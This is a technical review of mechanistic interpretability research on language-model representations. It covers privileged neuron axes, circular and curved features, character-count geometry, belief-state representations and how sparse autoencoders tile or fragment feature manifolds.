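In *On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations*, Brown, Vyas and Bansal (2023) tested whether later layers could adapt to a rotation. They took an image classifier with 92% accuracy, rotated the input to one layer's activation function, froze that layer and retrained the later ones. They then did the same to the next layer, and so on. The error rose about as much as it did when the frozen layers had random weights. Because the rotation came before the activation function, no matrix multiplication afterwards could undo it, whereas the rotation in *Network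 Dissection* came after the activation function and could be undone by multiplying by $Q^\top$. The trained weights therefore depend on the axes along which the activation function acts, though a network trained from scratch might do equally well with different axes.

Brown and colleagues also found that the axes of separately trained networks did not match. They paired the neurons of two networks one to one to maximize the total covariance. The correlation stayed far below 1, even when they made the networks 32 times wider. At all but the smallest widths, it was lower for trained networks than for untrained ones. When both networks shared two frozen early blocks, however, their later neurons matched much better.

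### Soft matching

A fairer way to test whether a network's axes are special is to compare the network with rotated versions of itself. Khosla and Williams (2023) made this comparison in *Soft Matching Distance*, but first needed a similarity score that works for networks of different widths. A simple method called semi-matching pairs each neuron with the most similar neuron in the other network, even if that neuron already has a partner. This makes wide networks look similar to everything. Suppose network $X$ has two neurons, $Y$ has two unrelated ones, and $Z$ contains copies of all four. $X$ and $Y$ both match $Z$ perfectly, although they have nothing in common.

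Soft matching gives every neuron a limited weight to distribute:

$$s = \max_P \sum_{i,j} P_{ij}\,\rho(x_i, y_j).$$

Here $\rho(x_i, y_j)$ is the correlation between neuron $i$ of one network and neuron $j$ of the other. The entries of $P$ cannot be negative, each row must sum to $1/N_x$, and each column must sum to $1/N_y$, where $N_x$ and $N_y$ are the numbers of neurons. In the example, each neuron in $X$ has weight 1/2, but each neuron in $Z$ can receive only 1/4. Half of the weight must go to unrelated neurons, so $X$ scores 0.5 against $Z$ instead of 1. For two networks of equal width, the best $P$ is a one-to-one pairing.

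The soft matching distance uses the same weights but minimises the squared distance between the neurons' responses. It satisfies the triangle inequality, so if $X$ and $Y$ are both close to $Z$, they cannot be far from each other.

Khosla and Williams gradually rotated one network's axes using fractional powers $Q^\alpha$ of a random rotation $Q$, where $\alpha = 0$ means no rotation and $\alpha = 1$ means the full rotation. The matching score fell steadily as $\alpha$ rose, in both early and late layers, for networks with different random starting weights, for two different architectures, and for networks trained on different image collections. This is consistent with Brown and colleagues' findings, because the neurons of two networks can match better than random axes would and still match poorly.

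*Privileged representational axes in biological and artificial neural networks* (Khosla, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) reports tests of this kind on several brain systems and on networks trained on natural sensory stimuli. The axes were consistent between individuals, between networks with different architectures and training objectives, and between brains and networks trained on the same sense. According to de Varda and colleagues, the work covered both vision and hearing, and the native axes came much closer to the best possible alignment than they do in language models.

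### Twelve language models

The residual stream of a language model is a harder case, because no activation function acts on its coordinates separately. De Varda and colleagues tested it in 12 models with 124 million to 3 billion parameters, from six families including Mamba, which is not a transformer. Their procedure takes a model's activations and a set of target responses to the same inputs. A target can be a unit in another model, a small volume of brain tissue or a linguistic label.

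1. Average the residual-stream vectors over the tokens of each sentence.
2. On a training set of sentences, match each target to the axis with the highest absolute correlation, and record whether the correlation is positive or negative.
3. Keep these matches and signs, compute the correlations on held-out sentences and average them over the targets.
4. Repeat the matching for ten random rotations, each applied in ten steps from slight to full.
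5. Use gradient descent to learn the rotation $Q^*$ that gives the highest matching score, starting from the native axes, and evaluate it on the same held-out sentences.

This is semi-matching, so it favours wide models. But the rotated model is as wide as the original, so comparing the two is still fair.

To compare models, de Varda and colleagues used 627 ordinary sentences and paired a small model, Pythia-160M, with each of the others and with a second copy trained from a different random seed. The average alignment was 0.27 with the native axes and 0.25 after a full rotation, a drop of 0.021 before rounding. Alignment fell in all 12 pairs. The two copies of Pythia had a higher initial alignment, 0.30, but rotation lowered it by about as much as in the other pairs.

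The brain data came from two experiments in which volunteers read the same sentences in a scanner. The targets were voxels in the brain's language network, small blocks of tissue that each contain many neurons. A full rotation reduced the average correlation from 0.065 to 0.054 (about 17%) in one experiment and from 0.071 to 0.052 (about 27%) in the other. All 12 models scored lower after rotation in both experiments. The correlations are small partly because the data are noisy. Even in the selected voxels, the average correlations between responses to the same sentences in two sessions were only 0.089 and 0.131.

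The linguistic targets test whether axes match human concepts. Three of the five sets contain right and wrong examples: invented words with correct or incorrect endings, grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, and phrases such as "caterpillars, and other insects" versus "caterpillars, and other gems". The other two contain people's ratings of words for six senses and for three aspects of emotion.

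| Target | Native minus rotated | Models with a positive difference | Best rotation for this target | One rotation shared by all targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Endings of invented words | 0.038 | 11 of 12 | 0.678 | 0.679 |
| Grammaticality (12 tasks) | 0.018 | 12 of 12 | 0.778 | 0.782 |
| Category membership | 0.046 | 10 of 12 | 0.590 | 0.589 |
| Sensory ratings | 0.054 | 11 of 12 | 0.598 | 0.583 |
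| Emotional ratings | 0.032 | 9 of 12 | 0.603 | 0.598 |

The learned rotation did better than the native axes for every model and every kind of target. For a single label, the best rotation only has to align one axis with the direction that best predicts the label, so its score is close to that of a linear probe. The scores of about 0.6 to 0.8 therefore mean that these features are fairly easy to read along some direction, and the native axes' lower scores mean that this direction usually doesn't align with a single neuron. A single shared rotation works almost as well because the space has hundreds of dimensions and there are only 23 labels.

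In the brain data, the native axes came closer to the best rotation found. When de Varda and colleagues included all the language voxels, the scores in one experiment were 0.037 for randomly rotated axes, 0.044 for native axes and 0.057 for the best rotation. In the other experiment, they were 0.036, 0.047 and 0.067. In both, the native axes scored about a third of the way from the random axes to the best rotation.

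### How much the gap means

De Varda and colleagues call the axes "partially canonical", which seems fair if "partially" gets enough weight. Squaring the correlations gives a rough effect size. Between models, one native axis explains about 7% of the variance in a typical target unit, and one randomly rotated axis explains about 6%. Random axes probably do this well because a few directions carry much of the variance in these models, so almost any axis picks up some of it.

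The consistency of the result is more impressive than its size. With 12 models, the smallest possible p-value is 0.0005, and the result reached it both between models and for the brain data. But the models are not independent, because four are versions of GPT-2 and every comparison between models involves Pythia-160M. The agreement across brains, labels and model families is more reassuring than the p-values.

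A few unusual coordinates could account for part of the gap. Suppose one of 768 coordinates has a standard deviation of 30 and the others have a standard deviation of 1. Rotation would spread the large coordinate's variance over all the axes, where it would make up more than half of the average variance per axis and obscure weaker signals. The native axes would then look better mainly because they keep one outlier separate. De Varda and colleagues found that the first token, and final tokens such as full stops, had enormous activations that inflated their results, so they excluded those tokens. Repeating the test without the largest remaining coordinates would show whether ordinary neurons also contribute to the gap.

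A signed matching score, which counts only positive correlations, can make native axes look worse than they are. This happens in GPT-2 XL, the largest GPT-2 model, because all units in its late layers vary together along one shared direction with the same sign. The native units can match voxels that rise along this direction but not voxels that fall, while a random rotation produces axes of both signs and can match either kind. De Varda and colleagues therefore used absolute correlations and restored the sign afterwards. With signed matching, the advantage of the native axes in the second brain experiment became marginal, but the other conclusions held.

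Most of the native axes' advantage develops during training. In five sizes of Pythia, the average gap between native and rotated scores was 0.003 before training, too small to distinguish from zero, and 0.014 at the end. The largest increase came after about 60 billion tokens of text. In all but the smallest size, both scores peaked early, fell and partly recovered while the gap between them grew. This net decline in the overall match between neurons may help explain why Brown and colleagues found so little agreement between trained networks.

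It isn't clear why separately trained models should share axes in the residual stream. The Adam optimizer can make those axes special, and elementwise activation functions make the axes special in other layers. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) proves that if two sufficiently small networks solve a sufficiently hard task and their adjacent layers are equivalent up to a linear map, their individual units must match. The theorem relies on elementwise activation functions, so it does not cover the residual stream. De Varda and colleagues suggest, but have not tested, that some residual-stream coordinates receive most of their input from a few neurons in layers that have these functions, and so respond as those neurons do.

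### Neurons with several meanings

Many neurons in language models are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several apparently unrelated things. A polysemantic neuron can still carry more information about a target than a random direction does, which is all the rotation test checks. Polysemanticity therefore doesn't prove that neuron axes are arbitrary.

In an invented example, a layer of 1,000 neurons represents 10,000 independent features of equal variance. Each feature acts on five randomly chosen neurons, equally strongly but with random signs, so each neuron responds to about 50 features. Every feature direction is 63 degrees from the nearest neuron axis. The correlation between a feature and one of its neurons is $1/\sqrt{50}$, or about 0.14. After a random rotation of the axes, the highest correlation between the feature and any of the 1,000 new axes is only about 0.03. An axis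 aligned with the feature direction has a correlation of about 0.3 with the feature, which is below 1 because other features interfere.

In the example, as in the language models, native axes rank above random ones and below the best rotation. A network can therefore store every feature off the axes, in superposition, and still have special axes, because each feature uses only a few neurons. A single neuron would still be a poor guide to any of these features. De Varda and colleagues found signs of this arrangement when they fitted linear readouts for the linguistic labels. In every model, the readout weights were more concentrated on a few units with the native axes than after rotation.

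A recurring axis also does not imply a discrete feature. Some neurons in image networks detect curves, each responding best to a particular range of orientations. Separately trained networks could all develop such neurons, and rotating their activation spaces would lower the matching score, even though orientation varies continuously.

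## Evidence for features that occupy curves and surfaces

When a language model represents the seven weekdays as points on a ring, the ring could be one feature that needs two dimensions or several simpler features that share a plane. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels and colleagues devised two statistical tests to distinguish these cases. They used the tests to search two language models for features that need two dimensions, then intervened on the weekday and month circles they found.

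### When a feature cannot be split

Take a cloud of points in a plane, one for each input on which the feature is active. Rotate and shift the plane in any way, and call the two new coordinates $a$ and $b$. The feature is separable if some choice makes the coordinates statistically independent:

$$p(a,b) = p(a)\,p(b).$$

Latitude and longitude are roughly like this. The feature is a mixture if some choice puts a share $w$ of the points exactly on the line $b = 0$ and leaves the rest off it:

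$$p(a,b) = w\,p_1(a)\,\delta(b) + (1-w)\,p_2(a,b),$$

where $\delta(b)$ places all the probability at $b = 0$. Features that are never active together, such as two breeds of dog, produce a mixture. A feature is irreducible if it is neither separable nor a mixture.

Real data never meet these conditions exactly, so Engels and colleagues measure how close they come. The separability index is

$$S(f) = \min_R I(a;b),$$

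where $R$ is the rotation and $I$ is the mutual information, the number of bits that knowing $a$ reveals about $b$. They try 1,000 angles and estimate $I$ by counting points in a 40-by-40 grid. Despite its name, a high separability index means that the feature is hard to separate. The $\epsilon$-mixture index is

$$M_\epsilon(f) = \max_{v,c}\, P\Big(|v\cdot f + c| < \epsilon\sqrt{\mathbb{E}[(v\cdot f + c)^2]}\Big).$$

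The mixture index is the largest share of the points that fits inside a narrow straight band. The band's half-width is $\epsilon$ times the root-mean-square distance of the points from its centre line, and gradient descent finds the line whose band contains the most points. An irreducible feature should have a high separability index and a low mixture index.

With $\epsilon = 0.1$ and the same grid, four noiseless shapes give these values:

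| Shape | Separability index | Mixture index |
|---|---|---|
| Round Gaussian cloud | 0 bits | 8% |
| Cross (two perpendicular lines) | 0.8 bits | 52% |
| Full ring | 2.5 bits | 22% |
| Seven equally spaced points on a ring | 2.0 bits | 29% |

A band along one arm of the cross contains all of that arm's points and 4% of the other's, or 52% of the total. On the ring, the band that contains the most points lies just inside the edge and holds only 22% of them.

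The seven points score much more like the ring than the cross. They strictly meet the definition of a mixture, because a line through any two of them contains two sevenths of the distribution, but this barely affects the index. The tests can therefore show that a feature needs two dimensions, but they provide little evidence about whether it is continuous.

### The weekday and month circles

Engels and colleagues looked for candidates by grouping the dictionary entries of a sparse autoencoder by cosine similarity, since these autoencoders tend to cover a curve with many similar entries. They rebuilt the activation vectors from one group at a time, projected the results onto pairs of principal components and computed both indices.

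In layer 7 of GPT-2 small, about 25,000 entries formed 1,000 groups. Three of these groups contained the weekdays, the months and the years of the twentieth century, each arranged in order around a circle. On a score that combined the two indices, the weekdays ranked 9th, the months 28th and the years 15th. The researchers had already picked out these three by eye while looking through about 500 groups for striking pictures, and had plotted the components in which the circles were clearest. The high ranks are therefore a useful check on the tests, but not on how the circles were chosen. In Mistral 7B, the researchers inspected about 2,000 groups and found only the weekdays and months. They do not know whether such features are rare or the method misses them.

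Co-occurrence statistics alone can produce a circle, so the interventions matter more than the plots. Engels and colleagues asked models questions such as which day is two days from Monday. Mistral 7B answered 31 of 49 weekday questions and 125 of 144 month questions correctly, and Llama 3 8B answered 29 and 143. GPT-2 answered only 8 and 10 correctly despite having circles for both weekdays and months, so a model can represent a circle without being able to calculate with it.

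The intervention on the weekday questions worked as follows:

1. Take the activation vectors at the weekday token and keep their first five principal components.
2. Fit a linear map from those components to a circle on which the seven days are equally spaced.
3. Choose a different day and move the activation vector to that day's point on the circle.
4. Replace the rest of the vector with its average over all the prompts, so that no other copy of the original day can affect the answer.
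5. Measure how far the model's scores move from the original answer to the answer for the new day.

In early layers, this worked almost as well as replacing the whole vector with one from a prompt about the new day. Two numbers are therefore enough to set the model's starting day, whereas seven perpendicular directions would span six dimensions around their mean. The plane the SAE found in layer 8 of Mistral also worked, though slightly less well than a circle fitted directly to that layer. When the researchers reused both in layer 6, the SAE plane still worked, but the fitted circle had no effect.

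Engels and colleagues also moved the vector to points inside and outside the circle. The model's answer depended mainly on the angle. But they recorded only the highest-scoring day, so their results would divide the plane into sectors even if the scores changed gradually within each one.

In the original plots, the days of the week and the months sit at the corners of a heptagon and a dodecagon, with nothing between adjacent corners, so the ring joining them is an interpolation. Mistral places "weekend" between Saturday and Sunday, and "winter" between December and January, but these are more words with their own positions. More direct evidence comes from phrases such as "very early on Monday" and "very late on Monday", which moved the activation towards the previous and next day respectively. These intermediate positions were observed, although Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in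 *Spokes, Not a Ring*, dispute that they represent time of day.

### From distances between meanings to distances along a curve

*The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models* (Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley, 2025) examines when the shape of such a curve should reflect the meaning of the feature. It defines a feature as a metric space, a set of values with a distance between any two of them. For dates, the distance could be the number of days between them around the year. As in Olah's account, each value has its own unit vector, and the feature's strength scales that vector.

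The first assumption is that a continuous map $\phi$ sends each value of a feature to a different unit vector. If the set of values is closed and bounded, the representation then has the same topology as the feature. A circle of values becomes a loop, an interval becomes a curve with two ends, and seven separate values become seven separate points. The assumption therefore allows both discrete and continuous features.

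The second assumption is that, for nearby values $z$ and $z'$, cosine similarity depends only on the distance $d(z,z')$ between them:

$$\cos(\phi(z), \phi(z')) = g\big(d(z,z')^2\big), \qquad g'(0) < 0.$$

Two unit vectors with cosine $c$ are $\sqrt{2 - 2c}$ apart. Since $g(0) = 1$, for very close values this gives

$$\|\phi(z) - \phi(z')\| \approx \sqrt{-2g'(0)}\; d(z,z').$$

The main theorem, proved by adding up many small steps, is that the length of any path along the curve is $\sqrt{-2g'(0)}$ times the length of the corresponding path through the feature's values. The straight-line distance between distant points need not follow this rule.

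For example, suppose that neighbouring dates have cosine 0.9995. The distance between them is then $\sqrt{0.001} \approx 0.032$, and the 365 steps of a full year add up to about 11.5. The largest circle on a unit sphere has circumference 6.28, so the curve must bend through further dimensions. Modell and colleagues suggest that bending helps because it lets later layers compute more functions of the value with a linear readout. They also found that the weekday and month circles in Mistral 7B rise and fall in a third dimension, which the usual flat plots don't show.

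They tested the theory on an OpenAI text-embedding model's embeddings of 365 dates and a large set of colour names, and on GPT-2 small's representations of the years of the twentieth century. They connected each point to its nearest neighbours and measured the shortest path between points through this network. They then compared the path lengths with the distances between the feature's values. The correlation was 0.97 for dates, and the match was weaker for colours.

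Calendar years were in almost perfect order along the curve, but the path lengths did not match the number of years between points, because recent years were too far apart. Modell and colleagues then tried $\log(2019 - \text{year})$, where 2019 is the year of GPT-2's release, and got a correlation of 0.99. On this scale, the step from 1998 to 1999 is nearly six times as long as the step from 1900 to 1901. That is plausible for a model trained on web text, but they chose the scale after the plain number of years had failed to fit, so the result is much weaker evidence than if they had predicted the scale in advance.

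These checks also interpolate between separate dates and years by joining them in a network of neighbours, which produces a path whether or not the model uses the values in between. The colour names cover their range more densely, but they are still a finite set. The theorem does not apply to a feature with only seven isolated values, because there are no paths between them. It describes how a continuous feature would look, but does not show that a given feature is continuous.

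*Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) found similar curved arrangements for age, temperature, days and colours in Llama-3.1-8B. Moving an activation vector between the average vectors for two values changed the model's output smoothly. Here too, the researchers created the intermediate vectors themselves by interpolation.

### How a language model counts characters in a line

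*When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed case. Much of the text used to train language models has a fixed line width. To predict a line break, a model must determine how many characters the current line contains and whether the next word will fit, though it receives text only as tokens. The researchers removed the line breaks from ordinary prose and rewrapped it at widths from 15 to 150 characters. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku learned the width from context and predicted the breaks reliably by the third line.

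A linear probe on the residual stream after the first attention layers recovered the character count with an $R^2$ of 0.985. This result is consistent with the model storing the count along a single direction, or along a twisting curve that rises steadily in one direction. To see the shape, Gurnee and colleagues averaged the layer 2 vectors for each count from 1 to 150. Six principal components captured 95% of the variance between these averages. The averages form something like a helix in the first three components and a more complicated twist in the next three.

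A straight line would represent the counts poorly because layer normalisation largely removes a vector's length, so the counts have to differ in angle. A line covers at most 180 degrees as seen from the origin, so neighbouring counts would be only about 1.2 degrees apart on average. Giving each count its own perpendicular direction would need 150 dimensions. The curve is a compromise that keeps nearby counts similar and distant ones distinct while using only a few dimensions.

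This compromise also explains why the curve ripples. Ideally, each count would resemble its neighbours and be perpendicular to all the others. Gurnee and colleagues show what happens to this pattern in a few dimensions by placing the points around a circle, where the best approximation keeps only the slowest waves. If a constant and the first two waves have equal weight, they use five dimensions, and two points at angle $x$ around the circle have cosine

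$$\frac{1 + 2\cos x + 2\cos 2x}{5}.$$

The similarity is 1 at 0 degrees, 0 at 72, −0.25 at about 104 and 0.2 at 180. It falls below zero and then rises above it again, as the researchers saw between the average vectors. They found the same rippling in a simulation of 100 points on a sphere in six dimensions, where each point attracted its nearest neighbours and repelled the rest.

Some attention heads use this curve to detect the end of a line. An attention head lets one token collect information from earlier ones. It multiplies the current token's vector by one matrix and each earlier token's vector by another, then gives more weight to the earlier tokens whose results have a larger inner product with the current token's result. These heads compare the current character count $i$ with the line width $k$, which the model stores on a similar curve at the previous line break.

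A simplified version with both curves as circles shows how this works. Let the count be $(\cos\omega i, \sin\omega i)$ and the width $(\cos\omega k, \sin\omega k)$, where the constant $\omega$ sets their spacing. If a head rotates the count by an angle $\omega\delta$, the inner product becomes

$$\cos\big(\omega(i + \delta - k)\big),$$

which is largest when exactly $\delta$ characters remain. In one dimension, a linear map could only multiply $i$ and $k$ by constants, and their product has no peak at a chosen difference. In the residual stream of Claude 3.5 Haiku, the probe directions for count and width never had a cosine above about 0.25. After one head's matrices had transformed them, the best-matching pairs had a cosine close to 1, with the width slightly larger than the count.

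One such head can't precisely distinguish how many characters remain. For example, one head responded in much the same way with 5 and with 17 characters remaining. The model uses several heads with different offsets, and their summed output traces a curve in two dimensions that separates the possible values. Later in the network, the number of remaining characters and the length of the next word lie in nearly perpendicular subspaces, so a flat boundary can separate words that fit from words that don't. On real data, a boundary fitted to the averages distinguished the two cases with a score of 0.91, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

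Gurnee and colleagues tested this account by changing the activations. Removing the character-count subspace greatly increased the model's prediction error on line breaks but had little effect on other tokens. In a prompt whose last line had 42 characters, they then replaced the average vector for the true count with the average for another count $c$:

$$x_{\text{new}} = x - \mu_{42} + \mu_c.$$

Making this change within the six dimensions was enough to alter whether the model broke the line. The researchers also predicted that inserting "@@" could disrupt the line break, because the heads that find the previous line break sometimes attend to "@@", which marks positions in records of code changes. Inserting it into ordinary prose did draw the heads' attention away and disrupt the line break, whereas most of 180 other two-character insertions left a line break as the model's top prediction.

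This is strong evidence that the model uses the geometry, but it does not fully establish that the representation is continuous. Character counts are whole numbers, so the curve connects 150 observed averages, and the replacement experiment moved vectors only between those averages. Averaging can also make a representation look smoother than it is. If individual vectors jumped between a few states, and the chance of each state changed gradually with the count, their averages would still change gradually. But probes for the count had a typical error of five characters, so the vectors for neighbouring counts probably overlap a great deal. The vectors therefore seem more likely to occupy a nearly continuous range of positions than 150 separate clusters. A nearly continuous range also seems more likely here than for the seven weekdays.

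### Beliefs as positions

Some features have meaningful intermediate values by definition. If a model assigns 50% probability to each of two possibilities, a natural place to represent that belief is halfway between the points that represent certainty in each. *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024) tested whether transformers represent beliefs this way by training small transformers on sequences from hidden Markov models, which move between unseen states and emit a token at each step.

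An ideal observer keeps a probability for each hidden state, written as a row vector $\eta$. After token $x$, the observer updates it to

$$\eta' = \frac{\eta\,T^{(x)}}{\eta\,T^{(x)}\mathbf{1}}.$$

Entry $(i,j)$ of the matrix $T^{(x)}$ is the probability of emitting $x$ and moving from state $i$ to state $j$, and the vector of ones $\mathbf{1}$ makes the new probabilities add up to 1.

One of their examples is a process that repeats three steps: emit 0, emit 1, emit a random bit. An observer who doesn't know which step is next starts with probability 1/3 for each. If the first token is 1, it must have come from the second or third step. The second was twice as likely to produce it, so the observer now gives probability 2/3 to the random step being next and 1/3 to the first step. If a 0 follows, the two remaining possibilities are equally likely. After another 0, the observer knows which step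 is next. With three hidden states, every belief is a point in a triangle whose corners represent certainty.

Shai and colleagues fitted a linear map from the residual stream to these probabilities. For a three-state process called Mess3, the theory predicts that the beliefs form a fractal, and the same fractal appeared in a plane of the model's 64-dimensional residual stream. It remained clear when they fitted the map on 20% of the data and tested it on the rest. When they instead fitted the map to beliefs shuffled among the inputs, it sent every input to the centre of the triangle, so the fractal was not an artefact of fitting 64 dimensions to a chosen shape.

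A linear map is plausible here. According to *Transformers learn factored representations* (2026), the probability of any future sequence $y$ is

$$\Pr(y \mid \text{past}) = \eta\,T^{(y)}\mathbf{1},$$

which is linear in $\eta$. Linearity is not strictly necessary, though. Shai and colleagues cite a transformer with hand-chosen weights that predicts one of their processes perfectly without representing the beliefs linearly.

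In Mess3, held-out inputs landed close to their predicted positions, so the researchers observed the intermediate positions rather than interpolating them. However, distances between beliefs in Mess3 closely match distances between next-token probabilities, which the model has to represent anyway, so the geometry could reflect either one. A second process, RRXOR, separates the two explanations. Distances in the model's representation matched distances between beliefs with an $R^2$ of 0.95, compared with 0.31 for next-token probabilities. But the map worked only when the researchers combined the activations of all layers. RRXOR also produces only 36 distinct beliefs, so a model may visit only a finite set of beliefs even though the space of possible beliefs is continuous by construction.

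Later work extends these results. *Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations* (2025) describes how attention could build the belief geometry. *Neural Manifold Geometry Encodes Feature Fields*, by Yocum, Allen and colleagues, generalises linear probes to features that are functions, including belief distributions. Shai and colleagues did not test whether their models used the belief representation, but *Beliefs in feedback* (2026) reports that transformers trained on two interacting processes represent a separate belief for each and causally rely on both.

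*Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026) studies an ordinary language model, Qwen3.5-9B, rather than a specially trained network. When Qwen was given only a long sequence from a hidden Markov model, linear probes could recover the correct beliefs from the activations it developed. For every process except Mess3, the activations predicted the beliefs better than the true next-token probabilities did. This suggests that belief geometry is not peculiar to small models, but the sequences were still artificial. Nobody can yet calculate the beliefs that an ideal observer would hold for ordinary text.

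## What sparse autoencoders can and cannot show about geometry

Researchers can search directly for features such as beliefs or character counts when they know what to look for. Otherwise, they usually train a sparse autoencoder (SAE) and inspect its dictionary of directions. An SAE produces a finite dictionary for any data, so finding one is weak evidence that a network's features are discrete.

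### A finite dictionary by construction

An SAE with $N$ latents takes in an activation vector $x$ and computes

$$f = \sigma(W_e x + b_e), \qquad \hat x = b_d + \sum_{j=1}^N f_j w_j.$$

The first formula is the encoder, which gives latent $j$ the strength $f_j$, and the second is the decoder, in which $w_j$ is the latent's dictionary entry. The function $\sigma$ may be a ReLU, or it may keep only the $k$ largest strengths, as in a TopK SAE. Training minimises

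$$L = \|x - \hat x\|^2 + \lambda\, S(f),$$

where $S$ is usually the sum of the strengths (an L1 penalty). TopK SAEs can do without this term because they limit the number of active latents directly.

The researcher chooses the dictionary size $N$ before training, and the loss does not test whether a finite dictionary is appropriate. An SAE trained on an isotropic cloud would also return $N$ directions, but its reconstructions would be poor. By a rough calculation, 64 active latents out of 32,768 could explain at most about a quarter of the variance of an isotropic cloud in 4,096 dimensions. With 256 active out of 65,536, the limit is about two thirds. SAEs of these sizes can explain over 85% of the variance in a language model's activation vectors, so the vectors are not isotropic. They could still form an elliptical cloud, because a few high-variance directions also make reconstruction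 easier. A fairer baseline is the reconstruction error on Gaussian data with the same covariance as the activations.

### Covering a circle with latents

A low error doesn't imply discrete directions either. Suppose the data are points on a unit circle, and the SAE has $N$ evenly spaced latents, of which only the nearest is active. If the angle to the nearest latent is $\varphi$, the best strength is $\cos\varphi$ and the squared error is $\sin^2\varphi$. The angle is equally likely to take any value between $-\pi/N$ and $\pi/N$, so the average error is

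$$E(N) = \frac{N}{2\pi}\int_{-\pi/N}^{\pi/N}\sin^2\varphi\,d\varphi = \frac12 - \frac{N}{4\pi}\sin\frac{2\pi}{N} \approx \frac{\pi^2}{3N^2}.$$

Doubling the number of latents cuts the error to about a quarter.

| Latents | Average squared error | Strength of the active latent | Cosine between neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.18 | 0.71 to 1 | 0 |
| 8 | 0.050 | 0.92 to 1 | 0.71 |
| 24 | 0.0057 | 0.991 to 1 | 0.97 |
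| 100 | 0.0003 | 0.9995 to 1 | 0.998 |

With 24 latents, the SAE explains 99.4% of the variance. Each latent responds to its own 15-degree arc and is practically either on or off. Anyone who looked only at the latents would see 24 discrete features, although the data are continuous. Researchers call this arrangement tiling.

In *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025) trained ReLU SAEs with an L1 penalty on a circle and found that the latents tile it. The loss fell slightly with each added latent and levelled off only after dozens. Four latents are enough for perfect reconstruction if two neighbours can be active together, so any further gain has to come from the penalty on the sum of activations. When two neighbours out of $N$ latents reconstruct each point exactly, that sum averages $\tan(\pi/N)/(\pi/N)$, which is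 1.27 for 4 latents, 1.05 for 8 and 1.006 for 24.

When the points also varied in distance from the centre, between 0.5 and 2, the SAEs stopped tiling. The loss levelled off at about two latents per dimension, one for each end of each axis. Michaud and colleagues saw this plateau with both ReLU and JumpReLU SAEs. A likely reason is that both use fixed thresholds. A latent with a threshold of 0.92 fires within 22.5 degrees of its direction for points at distance 1, within about 62 degrees at distance 2, and never at distance 0.5. TopK SAEs select latents by rank, which doesn't depend on distance, so they could still tile.

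### When tiling crowds out rarer features

Latents that tile a common curve are not available for rarer features. Michaud and colleagues modelled this trade-off by assuming that each latent serves one feature and that features occupy perpendicular subspaces. Training then amounts to choosing the number of latents $n_i$ for each feature so as to minimise

$$\sum_i p_i L_i(n_i) \quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_i n_i = N,$$

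where $p_i$ is the frequency of feature $i$ and $L_i(n_i)$ is the loss on that feature with $n_i$ latents.

If every feature is a single on-or-off direction, one latent is enough for each, and an SAE with $N$ latents finds the $N$ most frequent features. For manifolds, Michaud and colleagues assume that the loss on a feature falls as $n^{-\beta}$ with the number of latents $n$ assigned to it, and that the frequency of the $i$-th most common feature follows $p_i \propto i^{-(1+\alpha)}$. The best allocation gives that feature $n_i \propto p_i^{1/(1+\beta)}$ latents. The number of features found then grows in proportion to $N$ if $\alpha < \beta$, but only as $N^{(1+\beta)/(1+\alpha)}$ if $\beta < \alpha$. With $\alpha = 0.5$ and $\beta = 0.05$, for example, an SAE with 100 times as many latents finds only about 25 times as many features.

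A single manifold can be enough to make a sparse autoencoder (SAE) find far fewer features than it has latents. In one simulation, where every feature except the most frequent was discrete, an SAE with 100 million latents found only 3 million features when $\beta$ was far below $\alpha$.

Michaud and colleagues do not claim that this happens in practice. They measured a $\beta$ of about 0.05 on hollow spheres in six to eight dimensions, but the plateau for points of varying length suggests a much larger value on realistic data. To estimate $\alpha$, they measured how fast firing frequency falls from the most to the least active latents in SAEs trained on Gemma 2. They found slopes between −0.57 and −0.74 and inferred an $\alpha$ of 0.5 to 0.7. This looks like a mistake. The slope in their model is $-(1+\alpha)$, so the measured slopes would make $\alpha$ negative and put the SAEs in the harmless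 regime. Either way, the estimate is uncertain because, as they point out, latents may not correspond one to one with features.

They also looked for tiling directly, since neighbouring latents that finely tile a curve should have very similar directions. In the Gemma SAEs, at most about 100 latents had a cosine above 0.97 with their nearest neighbour. In the SAE they examined more closely, those neighbours never fired. This is decent evidence against very fine tiling, but the test would miss coarser tiling. Latents evenly spaced around a circle have cosines above 0.97 with their neighbours only if there are at least 26 of them. Seven latents on a ring of weekdays would have neighbouring cosines of only 0.62.

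### How SAEs represent curves in a language model

Bhalla and colleagues start from the opposite end, with curves already identified in Llama 3.1 8B, and ask how SAEs represent them. They say that an SAE captures a manifold if one small, fixed group of latents $S^*$ reconstructs every point on it:

$$\Big\|x - \sum_{i \in S^*} f_i(x)\,w_i\Big\| \le \varepsilon \quad\text{for all } x \text{ on the manifold.}$$

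The number of latents in the group should be close to the number of dimensions the manifold spans. It must sometimes be larger, because the latents' activation strengths are never negative. For example, a circle around the origin lies in a plane but needs at least three latents.

An SAE can also reconstruct the manifold without capturing it, in either of two ways.

| Pattern | Latents active along the curve | Tendency to fire together |
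|---|---|---|
| Capture | The same small group everywhere | Mostly positive |
| Shattering | Different latents on each stretch | Strongly negative |
| Dilution | Many latents in overlapping sets | Mixed |

Capture, shattering and dilution all appeared in a test on artificial data that mixed 48 known shapes, such as circles, spheres and helices, in 128 dimensions. The SAE captured the shapes best when it could use about four latents at once. A lower limit led to shattering, and a higher one led to dilution.

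Bhalla and colleagues trained five kinds of SAE (L1, JumpReLU, TopK, BatchTopK and Matryoshka) on the residual stream of Llama's layer 19. Each SAE had 8 or 16 times as many latents as the layer has dimensions. For each manifold, they picked latents one at a time, always taking the one that explained the most remaining variance. On average, the variance explained kept rising well after the number of latents passed the manifold's number of dimensions, which indicates dilution.

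Individual latents responded to stretches of a curve. Goodfire's *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?* reports that on the temperature curve, a latent for cold weather fired at one end and a latent for extreme heat fired at the other. Most SAEs represented years with some latents for the decade and others for years ending in a particular digit. The final-digit latents may partly reflect tokenization, if the final digit is often its own token.

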